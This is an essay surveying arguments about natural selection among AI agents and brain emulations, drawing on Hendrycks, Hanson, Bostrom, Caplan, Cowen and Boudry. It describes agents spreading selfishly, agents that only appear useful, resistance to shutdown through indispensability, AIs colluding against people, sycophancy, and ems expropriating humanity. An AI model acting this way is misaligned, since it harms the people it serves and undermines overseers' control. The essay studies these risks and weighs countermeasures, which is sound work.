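# Accepting, adapting to or resisting competitive selection among AI agents

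## What competitive selection among AI agents means, and how people respond to it

Competitive selection among AI agents is the process by which the types of agent that gain resources or are copied faster come to make up more of the population. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. For example, it might run an advertising campaign, or look for faults in software and repair them. Some forecasters expect this process to determine in the long run which kinds of agent exist and what they value, and doubt that anyone can stop it. Others accept much of that forecast but still want to restrain the process. A few welcome the process and would let it run. The debate predates today's AI systems. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) asked whether evolution among future minds, if left alone, might remove everything that people now care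 about, and what anyone could do about it.

### How selection works

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of a population differ (variation). Offspring resemble their parents, at least in how well they do (inheritance). Some variants survive and multiply faster than others (unequal success, or differential fitness). As long as all three hold, the make-up of the population changes. The conditions don't require genes, and Lewontin noted that inheritance could pass through culture as well as chromosomes. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster, because its share of the total keeps rising. Biologists generally accept the three conditions as a fair summary, according to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*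 (2026), and most of the objections concern genetic drift, which is change in a population due to chance.

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the conditions for natural selection to AI agents. For him, inheritance requires only that new versions resemble old ones, whether someone copied the code, adjusted it, or trained a new system on the same data. He imagines users adapting a general agent to their own needs, with some replacing the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law".

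Suppose 100 copies of a debt-collecting agent are at work, 99 with the strict instruction and one with the loose one. Every month firms copy the versions that bring in money and drop those that do not, so that the number of strict copies grows by a net 10 percent a month and the number of loose copies by 30 percent. The loose version is in the majority after 28 months. After five years it makes up more than 99 percent of the agents, even though there are also about 300 times as many strict copies as at the start. Firms produce this result by keeping the versions that make money, without any of them setting out to make most debt collectors lawless.

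AI models already have family histories of roughly this kind. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of such models, and drew family trees linking base models to the versions other developers made from them. Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, five were finetunes (versions trained further) and 13 were quantizations (compressed copies). Only two of the 18, both finetunes, had offspring.

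The analogy with biology fails in one respect. Two finetunes of the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Random mutation would not produce this pattern; developers are making similar changes on purpose. The study compared models' labels and documentation, such as licence, language and task, rather than their behaviour, so it shows unequal reproduction but not which behaviour, if any, caused it.

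In some newer systems, the agents make the changes themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code, test the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. In the paper's mathematical model, selection alone can take arbitrarily long to adapt a population if the best type starts out rare, because it can only multiply types that already exist. Agents that learn and pass on what they have learned avoid this limit.

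Which traits succeed depends on the environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which strands of RNA copied themselves with the help of an enzyme. In the presence of a chemical that interfered with copying, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Over twenty minutes, the ratio of mutants to originals would therefore grow about 35-fold with the chemical and stay the same without it. The rule that determines which traits make a type spread is called the fitness function. Bostrom points out that for agents living in a society, laws, institutions and other people's attitudes are part of that rule.

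### Ems, singletons, evolutionary futures and value erosion

Much of the older writing concerns copied people rather than designed programs. An emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Bostrom, who calls it an upload, describes how one might be made: freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices, use software to map the neurons and their connections from the scans, and run the result on a powerful enough computer. An em could copy itself almost instantly and its copies would need no childhood, so a population of ems might double in days or less. The economist Robin Hanson based a forecast on this idea in his book *The Age of Em*. His world arises without any single moment of takeover, and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, sums it up as one in which evolved machine agents have displaced humans from the economy and live in a Malthusian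 state, meaning that their numbers grow until income falls to about what survival requires.

A singleton is the opposite of Hanson's world, which has many competitors and no one in charge of them. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. Singletons interest Bostrom because they can solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. He says the chief danger is that if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole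 civilisation.

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, defines an evolutionary future as one that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Assadi's example is the spread of farming. Farmed land fed more people than the same land used for hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and foragers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and sicker than foragers, and most people would probably have refused the change, but they were never offered the choice. A future can include markets and elections without being evolutionary if people set up the competition deliberately, for a purpose. A compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied is not an evolutionary future either.

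Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" to generalise a familiar worry about AI companies, that developers in an intense race cut corners on safety. Wherever upholding a human value reduces competitive performance, strong enough competition gives people a reason to sacrifice that value. He suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality. In the long run, forms of life with bad values (he lists countries, companies and autonomous AIs) could spread and make those values permanent. Value erosion is a loss by definition, whereas Assadi defines an evolutionary future without reference to good or bad, so getting from one concept to the other requires a further argument about ethics.

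### Forecast, fatalism and endorsement

People who write about selection often conflate three claims. The forecast is that selection will probably shape the long-run future. Fatalism is the claim that nothing anyone does now can change whether or how it does so. Endorsement is the claim that the result is acceptable or good.

A formula of Assadi's helps to pull the first two apart. He measures how tractable value erosion is by a subtraction:

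tractability = P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, given an effort to stop it)

Replacing "value erosion" with "evolutionary future" removes a hidden value judgement from the calculation. The forecast is then a claim that the first probability is high, and fatalism is a claim that the difference between the two probabilities is zero. Someone who puts them at 90 and 60 percent holds the forecast but is not a fatalist, because on those numbers effort makes a large difference. Someone who puts both at 90 percent holds the forecast and is a fatalist. Someone who puts both at 40 percent is a fatalist without holding the forecast. A person could reach this last position through uncertainty about physics. Assadi mentions the possibility that the physics of space will one day make holding resources much easier than seizing them, which would free groups from the need to compete. A person who thought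 that everything depended on such facts, and did not know what they were, could believe that present effort is useless without making a prediction.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that the agents it spreads will tend to be selfish, in the sense that they propagate themselves to the detriment of others. He does not endorse this outcome, and he proposes ways to counteract it, including better-designed motives, constraints on what agents may do, and institutions that reward cooperation. Bostrom is more guarded. He argues that no one has good grounds for confidence that the bad outcome won't happen, but says explicitly that he is not predicting it.

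People can also endorse competitive selection without believing it is inevitable. One person might think a fiercely competitive future would be good but expect a singleton to prevent it. Another might grant that a world government could halt selection and still prefer selection. That person could cite the economist Bryan Caplan's warning, quoted by Assadi, that a global totalitarian state would have no rival left to show its rulers that a better way of life was possible.

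Competition leaves single actors little room, which makes it tempting to treat a forecast as inevitable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Dafoe describes how pressure from a group with an advantage eventually reaches all the others, which either adopt its ways or lose their resources. This is a strong reason to think no group can opt out alone, but much weaker evidence about what groups could do together. As Assadi points out, Stone Age foragers had no means of global coordination, and later generations may have some.

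Endorsing a predicted outcome requires a premise about value, which success alone cannot supply. Assadi notes that fitness and goodness are different properties. They may well go together to some extent, since evolution played a large part in making the present world, which contains many good things, but nobody has shown that they always do.

### Six responses

Bostrom described two passive responses in 2004, which differ in the same way. Both concern what he calls eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and spend resources on things worth having for their own sake, such as friendship, art or play. If agents without these traits turn out to be fitter, one response is to do nothing, in the belief that the fitter agents are worthier owners of the world's resources. Bostrom thinks few people would say this openly but finds it quite possible that some hold a related view without admitting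 it, such as deference to a "natural order" or the idea that might makes right. He replies that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that outcome good.

The other passive response is to lament the outcome as terrible but conclude from evolutionary theory that no one can prevent it. Bostrom replies that no fundamental principle stops people from learning to steer their own evolution, though he thinks this would take a coordinated change to the fitness function.

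The table sets these two beside four more active responses.

| Response | What it assumes | Holder or source |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome it | The fitter agents deserve the future | Described, and rejected, by Bostrom |
| Resign oneself | The outcome is bad and out of anyone's hands | Described, and rejected, by Bostrom |
| Adapt | Those who compete well now can live by their own values later | The researcher Carl Shulman, as Assadi reports |
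| Protect near-term welfare | The long run is out of reach, but the lives of those in the transition are not | Assadi supplies a premise, without drawing the conclusion |
| Shape the starting conditions | Early institutions and values last | John Adams, writing in 1787, as Assadi quotes him |
| Intervene | People can restrain or redirect selection | Hendrycks |

Hanson argues for accepting that our descendants will differ from us. This is milder than welcoming whatever wins, so he does not fit neatly into any one row.

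Shulman suggests that a group with unusual values could compete as hard as everyone else until it was safe from its rivals, and then turn to those values. This depends on such a period of safety ever arriving. The case for protecting near-term welfare rests on Assadi's suspicion that value erosion is harder to reduce than more acute risks. If concern about value erosion makes most sense on theories of history that give decision-makers little influence, then people who hold those theories should doubt their own influence too. That is a reason to expect their efforts to achieve little, but it doesn't show that they would achieve nothing. Adams expected the new American institutions to last for thousands of years, and he thought that if they started out wrong, only an accident would ever bring them back to the right path.

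Those who want to intervene disagree about how soon it is necessary. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, call for regulation at once rather than waiting for full certainty, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, whom they are answering, agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI systems would be a grave threat but thinks they overstate how near it is. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, Müller and colleagues' main demand is that the "reproduction" of AI systems stay under complete, central human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, are sympathetic but argue that before regulators can control copying or inheritance, they need a repeatable test of whether a given deployment has become capable enough of evolving to warrant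 such control.

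## How an economy of copyable minds pushes out whatever does not compete

The most detailed forecast of selection among minds comes from economics. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if ems, which he then called uploads, arrived before anyone could program human-level intelligence from scratch. Because copies need no childhood, the supply of skilled workers could grow as fast as factories could build computers to run them.

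### The contract lawyer and her copies

Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, who would start without the original's job, spouse or possessions. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends largely on what the copy could earn. When wages are well above the lowest she would accept, the copy can even borrow the money for her own hardware and repay it from her salary. So the lawyer keeps agreeing to copies until the wage for contract lawyers has fallen to that minimum.

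Most uploads might find this repellent and refuse, but that would not keep wages up. A few willing uploads can fill every vacancy with copies of themselves. If there are too many of them to fix wages among themselves, pay falls to near the lowest wage that any competent upload lawyer will accept. Many of the previous lawyers lose their jobs, and copies of a single person make up a large fraction of the profession.

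Each round of copying favours people who will work for less and who value life even when it is hard. Few productive people today would work for bare subsistence, and Hanson agrees that human preferences would set a floor on wages if they stayed constant, but this selection changes them. Investors speed up the change by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay a loan. Attitudes to death change as well, because an em who thinks deleting a short-lived copy is no worse than forgetting a drunken party will take jobs that others turn down.

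Hanson expects selection over many generations to favour whatever gives a lineage of ems the best long-term return, so he doesn't expect ems to become as poor as possible. Those who copied themselves recklessly would multiply for a while and then lose out. Leisure would survive if it improved their work enough to justify the time, but spending that contributed nothing to productivity would disappear.

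Hanson (2016) extended the scenario to a whole society in *The Age of Em*, including its cities, law, religion and love affairs. In a talk on the book, he estimates that most ems would be copies of the few hundred most productive humans. He also describes a plumber who remembers working two hours a day for twenty years, but each day a thousand copies of him each do a two-hour job, and only one of them continues to the next day. About 99 percent of the hours that anyone pays to run the plumber are spent working.

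The talk also explains why such an economy might grow very fast. Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years since industry began. Factories can already make machines quickly, but extra machines are of little use without extra workers. If factories could make the workers too, output might double every month. Biological humans could no longer earn wages, but they would start out owning all the capital, and as a group they would get rich very quickly. Anyone who had only their ability to work would starve without insurance or some sharing arrangement. Hanson's method assumes strong competition, little regulation and nobody in charge, and he says such a world can produce results nobody likes. That makes his scenario an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense.

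### Why fast growth does not keep incomes up

Bostrom explains the past two centuries of rising living standards, which seem to count against any forecast of a return to subsistence, as a temporary effect of what he calls an evolutionary disequilibrium. People's desires evolved in an environment that no longer exists, and most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Hardly any man donates to sperm banks at every opportunity, and couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Humans also reproduce slowly. A couple can have at most about one child per year, and each child takes about a decade and a half to become able to reproduce. Because people want few children and reproduce slowly, output has grown faster than population and average income has risen. Copying removes the biological limit at once, and selection would gradually weaken the preference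 for few offspring.

Suppose that average income starts at 1,000 times subsistence, that output doubles every year, and that the em population doubles every month. After t years, output has grown by a factor of 2^t and population by a factor of 2^(12t), so income per head has fallen by a factor of

2^(12t) / 2^t = 2^(11t)

Setting this equal to 1,000 gives t ≈ 0.91 years, or about 11 months. By then output has risen by 87 percent and the population has grown nearly 1,900-fold.

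Even if the economy doubled every month, as Hanson expects, a population that doubled every week would use up the same thousandfold margin in about three months. Bostrom adds that settling space in every direction at the speed of light would not prevent this, because the resources within reach would grow only as a power of time, while copying is exponential. A welfare scheme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and allowed unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt.

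The calculation assumes that nobody limits copying and that there is enough hardware. Each copy needs a computer, so a shortage of computers would slow the fall in income. For an em, subsistence means earning enough to rent the computer that runs it. A poor em need not be hungry, ill or badly housed, since a virtual mansion costs almost nothing extra to simulate, but it would lack time free from paid work.

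### From one percent to a majority

Falling wages affect everyone, but they don't show how quickly one type of agent replaces another. For that, suppose two types both grow exponentially and one grows faster by s per year. The ratio of the faster type to the slower is then multiplied by e^s every year. If the faster type starts with a share x0 of the population, its share after t years is

x(t) = x0·e^(st) / (1 − x0 + x0·e^(st))

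The type's share reaches half when e^(st) equals (1 − x0)/x0. If it starts at 1 percent, this ratio is 99, so reaching half takes ln 99 / s, or about 4.6/s.

| Growth advantage per year | From 1% to 10% | From 1% to 50% | From 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,200 years | 2,300 years | 4,600 years |
| 2% | 120 years | 230 years | 460 years |
| 20% | 12 years | 23 years | 46 years |

A faster-growing type that begins as one in a million needs only three times as long to reach half the population as one that begins as one in a hundred. The size of its growth advantage matters much more. In an economy that doubles monthly, a lineage that doubled twice a month would go from 1 percent to half in under seven months, while a lineage that grew only 10 percent faster than the rest would need five and a half years. Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two, so small advantages would not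 have time to reshape it. Most of the change in values that he predicts would have to come from the initial choice of whom to copy.

The formula also assumes that the advantage, s, stays fixed, but 230 years is long enough for a tax, a law or imitation by rivals to shrink or reverse it.

A type of agent that loses share can still grow in absolute numbers, as the law-abiding debt collectors did. Bostrom therefore distinguishes agents that run out of resources and die from agents that survive indefinitely as a shrinking fraction of the population. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the faster growers use matter and energy that others would have put to better use.

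### Bostrom's two scenarios

Hanson's ems remain recognisably human, but Bostrom describes two ways in which competition could change minds further. In the first, engineers learn to separate an upload's mental abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules built to a common standard work together better and so earn more. An upload sees no reason to know arithmetic when it can rent an arithmetic module, then applies the same reasoning to language, and finally hires a certified executive module to manage its life. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking may enjoy it, as some people enjoy growing their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

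The result might be a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious beings in it. Bostrom compares its inhabitants to today's corporations, which are highly complex but which most people value only for the sake of the humans involved. He objects to such a society because its wealth would benefit nobody, not because its inhabitants would be machines. He thinks a world of conscious machines could be as good as a world of conscious animals.

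This scenario depends on minds being divisible into modules without losing efficiency. Bostrom concedes that a mathematics module may work well only with the language module it developed alongside, in which case the best unit might still be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident that this is so. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which nobody can copy or rewire at will.

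In the second scenario everyone stays conscious, but humour, games, art, friendship and other things people enjoy for their own sake become rare or vanish. The fittest life is endless repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. People enjoy play and music because those tastes helped their ancestors, or at least did them no harm, but they may not help in a different environment.

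Bostrom doubts that display would keep these activities going. A peacock's tail signals health because only a healthy bird can spare the resources to grow one, and future minds might write poetry to prove their quality in the same way. But much of the display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads reproduce by copying. Minds that someone can inspect directly may also have easier ways to prove their quality. Even if extravagant display survived, it might take a worthless form. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying great quantities of their own wealth. Bostrom offers these points only as reasons not to count on display.

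### The race for unclaimed space

Subsistence on Earth wouldn't end the competition if there was unclaimed territory elsewhere. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who spread between "oases" such as stars. A colony lands, grows for a time and launches "seeds", most of which die on the way. Whoever lands first owns the oasis, since it is hard to see how anyone could enforce an earlier claim against ships travelling close to the speed of light.

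Colonists at the frontier choose how far and how fast to send their seeds, how well to protect them, and how long to stay before launching. If x is the distance between one colony and the next, and T is the time between them including the stay, the frontier advances at speed x/T. For a lineage to replace itself, on average at least one of each colony's seeds must reach a new oasis. If more than one does, some members of the lineage can give up the surplus for speed, by leaving a little earlier or flying a little further, and they become the new frontier. This continues until no surplus is left. At a stable leading edge, colonies grow enormously and then use what they have grown to launch seeds, of which on average one succeeds.

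Colonists who stop to enjoy an oasis fall out of the lead. The model needs values that vary or mutate, colonies free to act on them, and a long enough race, but it doesn't need colonists who are greedy by nature. Oddly, it also implies that lone inhabited systems like ours could exist well behind the frontier among large amounts of unused resources, because the few stragglers would be hurrying to catch up.

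All of this depends on the absence of coordination. Hanson (2008) says explicitly that the mix of behaviour among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. The number of generations also matters. Hanson's settlers make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. *Space races*, a later analysis, considers long-range settlement in a few generations with modest resources, and suggests that internal competition might then lead to different strategies. Carl Shulman, on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), uses a contest between "Locusts" and "Eudaimonians" to raise the question of how large an advantage pure expansion gives over a civilisation that stops to live well.

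### Would ems be docile, enslaved or content?

Caplan, Hanson's colleague and friend, grants the technology for the sake of argument but disputes what competition would select. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he asks why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. Hanson often infers how ems would behave from how people behave, and those inferences fail if Caplan is right. Caplan also asks why employers would not use pain to motivate ems. Hanson had taken the rarity of pain in modern workplaces as evidence that it is a poor motivator. Caplan answers that modern workers would quit, which an em might be unable to do. Caplan (2016) expects a large majority of ems to be slaves in effect, partly because most humans, and so their legal systems, would not see ems as human.

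Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, replies that most people in history were not slaves even when competition was fierce, and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labour. He adds that nobody gets the best out of the world's few hundred most productive people by torturing them. Caplan's rejoinder, *The Age of Em*, points out that the research Hanson relies on covers workers who are free to leave. His counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not leave, feared execution and built the bomb quickly. The historical record on slavery may also be less clear than Hanson suggests. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016), which takes no position on ems, finds some statements in Hanson's short survey of the literature wrong.

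Hanson's mechanism makes workers more likely to be docile but less likely to be tortured. An employer who can search all of humanity for someone who likes the job, and then copy that person a million times, has little reason to coerce anyone.

Caplan checked a sample of pages from *The Age of Em* and judged it about 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted again, leaving out claims he thought Caplan had misread or not really judged. That left 19 verdicts, 12 of them negative. Six of the 12 depended on Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots in temperament.

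They also disagree about growth. Caplan thinks monthly doubling of the economy would run into hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning to natural resources, and gives it odds of one in a million even if ems exist. Hanson says the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and to industry. Caplan's scepticism is reasonable for a forecast this far outside experience. But rising output holds incomes up, so slower growth would bring wages down to subsistence sooner, unless the same bottlenecks also limit the supply of computers.

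The main danger for biological humans would be losing their property. Hanson's "reasonable hope" is that ems would leave them alone, much as workers today leave pensioners alone, because robbing them would threaten institutions that everyone relies on. Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity. If ems run fast enough for about 100 generations to pass in a human year, the chance over that year is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 40 percent. Caplan (2016) reports that in a public debate Hanson put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30 percent. Hanson replied in a comment that he had meant at most 30 percent.

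Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, liked Hanson's book but thought the future it describes was not strange enough. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he discusses Hanson's suggestion that ems might accept crude mental adjustments, such as suppressing sexual desire. Alexander expects employers to go further, first giving workers permanent stimulants and then controlling their reward centres directly. He sees almost no interesting difference between ems at that stage and what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he draws from the philosopher Nick Land. His example is a battery company that replaces its workers, its inventor and its chief executive with machines, each time for good commercial reasons. Eventually algorithms run every firm, the firms sell only to one another, and the economy keeps growing with no people in it.

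Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, thinks this underrates how useful ordinary human traits are. Breaks raise output even in motivated workers, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and people who look after their relationships, which love and sex can help them do, often get ahead of those who attend only to the task. A competitive designer would rather repair and reuse such traits than discard them. But Hanson makes this argument for the early em era and offers no long-term assurances. Bostrom's scenarios concern the period after minds can be redesigned, so both could be right.

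The remaining question is whether the lives of ems would be good. According to the publisher's summary of *The Age of Em*, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." Alexander accepts that a utilitarian would find it hard to object to people who are happy working eighteen hours a day, but notes that *Brave New World* also has full employment and plenty of food. He feels entitled to defend his own values even if they are provincial and arbitrary. Hanson replies that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job, is the sort of person an em economy would copy, and that most of the people we admire are workaholics. His reply is a good answer to the claim that a life of work has no value. The ems' contentment is weaker evidence, because they would be copies of people chosen for being content with such lives, whatever else those lives lacked.

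Alexander also disputes Hanson's prediction that brain emulations will arrive before other human-level AI. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years. They usually said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability, so he inferred that two to four centuries of work remained. Alexander preferred published surveys, which gave less than fifty years. He added that engineers seldom succeed by copying biology. The first cars had no muscles, and brain modellers in 2016 were still struggling to simulate a worm. He has been right so far, since AI agents now do commercial work and nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson's wage argument does not depend on which comes first, because it requires only workers that are cheap to copy, and he applies it to any robot that can do what people do. His predictions about em marriages, clans and holidays are harder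 to apply to AI agents, and whether today's agents evolve as his ems would is a separate question.

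## Whether AI agents are really subject to natural selection

Hendrycks points out that web browsers meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. New versions keep much of the old code, people install the ones they like, and the others disappear, as Internet Explorer did in 2022. By his account, this process made browsers better at meeting their users' needs. So the three conditions alone don't show that AI agents will turn against people. To reach that conclusion, Hendrycks also needs the premises that competition will weaken human control over which agents survive and that competing agents will tend to become selfish.

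### From competition to selfish agents

The argument starts with companies' incentives. Agents are cheaper than employees, so firms hand them routine work. Supervisors check the results carefully at first, but after months without a mistake the checking looks like a waste of money. Instructions also become vaguer. If an agent has produced successful advertisements from detailed briefs for a year, its owner may just tell it to run the next campaign, and give it a bank account and the power to hire people. Firms that refuse to delegate this much lose business to competitors that do.

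Armed forces are under even more pressure. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but are certain to lose the war if they hold back and the enemy doesn't. They could rationally accept the risk of losing control. Eventually agents would design their own successors, perhaps producing several generations in a few minutes, and the original programmers' intentions would matter less and less.

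Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it spreads at others' expense, even without intending to. By this definition, an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish. This broad definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfish agents, but it includes many agents that don't threaten human control. His more alarming examples do concern control. Owners will hesitate to switch off an agent that has become part of their daily operations, so it will outlast one they can easily do without. If owners can't tell useful agents from ones that only appear useful, both kinds will spread.

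Evolution also produces cooperation, as when vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. Hendrycks argues that the usual causes of cooperation would not protect humans. Reciprocity lasts only while both sides have something to offer, and very capable AIs might gain as little from people as people gain from ravens. Kin selection, according to the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, favours helping a relative when

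rb > c

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Humans and AIs are hardly related at all, while AIs may be near-copies of one another, so kin selection would make them favour their own kind. Selection between groups tends to produce loyalty within a group and hostility towards outsiders. Hendrycks does not want to rely on AIs reasoning their way to morality either. That would require moral truths that reason can discover, that are good for humans, and that AIs choose to act on.

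He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already weakens control. Engineers could read the rules that Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, followed when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and could beat typical human players after two hours, but its strategy was much harder to inspect. Large language models then developed abilities, some of them dangerous, that their developers had not foreseen. Developers did accept less transparency in return for better performance. But an opaque system isn't necessarily selfish, so this history supports the premise about control better than the premise about selfishness.

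Hendrycks proposes several countermeasures and expects each to have flaws. Developers could give an agent a "moral parliament", in which simulated delegates for different ethical theories bargain and vote on what to do. A separate module, an "artificial conscience", could block harmful actions even when nobody is watching. Groups of AIs could band together against any member that tried to seize power, though this would fail if one agent were stronger than all the rest combined, or if the whole group colluded against people. He advises against granting AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would make it harder for people to remove dangerous ones. He also urges companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure itself.

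### When people do the choosing

Hendrycks supports his conditions with the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait changes in a population. When copies match their originals exactly, it reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait an agent has, w is the number of copies it leaves (counting itself if it survives), and a bar marks an average. In the example of the 100 debt-collecting agents, z is 1 for the single agent with the loose instruction and 0 for the 99 strict ones. The loose agent leaves 1.3 copies a month and each strict one leaves 1.1, so the covariance is 0.00198 and the average number of copies is 1.102. The loose type's share therefore rises by about 0.18 percentage points in the first month. A trait spreads if the covariance is positive and shrinks if negative. The equation holds in either case, so it can't be used to predict whether selfishness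 will spread, which depends on who decides what to copy and what they can see.

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asks for a model that includes the people who use AIs. He wants it to make two assumptions. The first is that people will keep and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, and he doubts that most people want ruthless assistants. The second is that people can make contracts with AIs, as employers do with staff. In economic theory, an employer can get ideal effort from a worker who is indifferent to risk by letting the worker keep the gains and bear the losses. If AIs dislike risk, they will shirk somewhat, and if they shirk completely, people may stop investing in them. Cowen also asks how Hendrycks could justify announcing a probability of doom above 80 percent without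 such a model.

The argument from contracts holds only if the AI wants the payment and has no easier way to get it. The argument from consumer choice is stronger, and Hendrycks accepts its claim that useful agents spread. He and Cowen disagree mainly about how long humans will choose which agents spread.

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy in which profit-seeking firms choose which AI systems to use. The firms use AI to automate parts of production, and AI also helps to produce and promote more AI, so machines can distort production in favour of machines. Unless AI systems are perfectly transparent, such machines destabilise every efficient arrangement, and the only stable outcome of competition reduces consumption to catastrophic levels. Human choice is therefore not a sufficient safeguard, at least in this idealised economy. How far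 the result applies to real firms depends partly on what they can do after discovering a bad machine, such as recalling or retraining it.

A simpler calculation shows how much detection can achieve. Suppose that the debt collectors multiply as before, but that every month owners find and delete a fraction d of the loose copies. The loose type then gains share only if

1.3(1 − d) > 1.1

or in other words if d is below about 15 percent. Owners don't have to catch every loose copy. They do have to want to catch them, and a firm that profits from lawbreaking may prefer not to look.

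Cowen has since called the selection pressures on AI models "relatively benign", in Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026). A model reproduces, in effect, when a satisfied customer buys the next version. He contrasts this with women's preference for unfaithful men, which can persist even though it makes the women worse off, because their sons may also be unfaithful and have many children. He sees nothing like that in the market for AI. His main exception is military buyers, who may want models that are good at killing. But armies also value obedience, so he thinks the danger lies with the people who give the orders.

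Cowen mentions that customers also reward sycophancy. This is a mild version of what worries Hendrycks, because users can prefer a model that flatters and agrees with them even when it gives them worse advice.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in treating evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. The more that intelligent planners direct it, the less Darwinian it is. They argue that AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but that it resembles domestication, in which breeders can select for docility and against aggression. Even intense market competition need not favour selfish agents if buyers want obedient ones. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing with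 one another.

Boudry adds in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that intelligence doesn't automatically come with a will to dominate. People have been selecting chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now far outplay any grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a chess program can only make chess moves, while an agent may have a browser, a bank account and access to rented computers.

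The comparison also depends on what domestication is. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) disputes the common view that domestication is a human achievement and that domestic species are under human control. It argues that these species emerged from a wider variety of interactions. If this is right, calling AI domesticated does not establish that anyone controls it.

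### The case that AI is becoming evolvable

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the opposing case in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist. According to Rana and Singh's summary, the paper treats replication, heredity, variation and selection as essential elements of life and says digital systems now have all four. This list is stricter than Hendrycks's, which does not require anything to copy itself.

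The paper separates breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. According to passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and his co-authors think AI could become dangerous well before it exceeds human intelligence. They suggest the critical milestone may be when a system becomes complex enough to evolve further complexity.

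They also think the comparison with livestock is falsely reassuring. Breeders of cattle and maize mostly change traits that don't affect human control, such as the taste of milk or the size of a stalk. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which narrows the gap in ability that lets people stay in charge. Control over copying is also dispersed, because anyone can modify an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published). Even if the original company selects for docility, a platform may favour versions that hold users' attention, and an attacker may favour versions that break into computers.

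Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still selection by breeders. Medieval farmers and dog owners produced widely differing varieties through countless separate, often unconscious decisions. If someone breeds an AI to carry out attacks or cause addiction, the harm comes from that person's intentions, as with cigarettes designed to be addictive.

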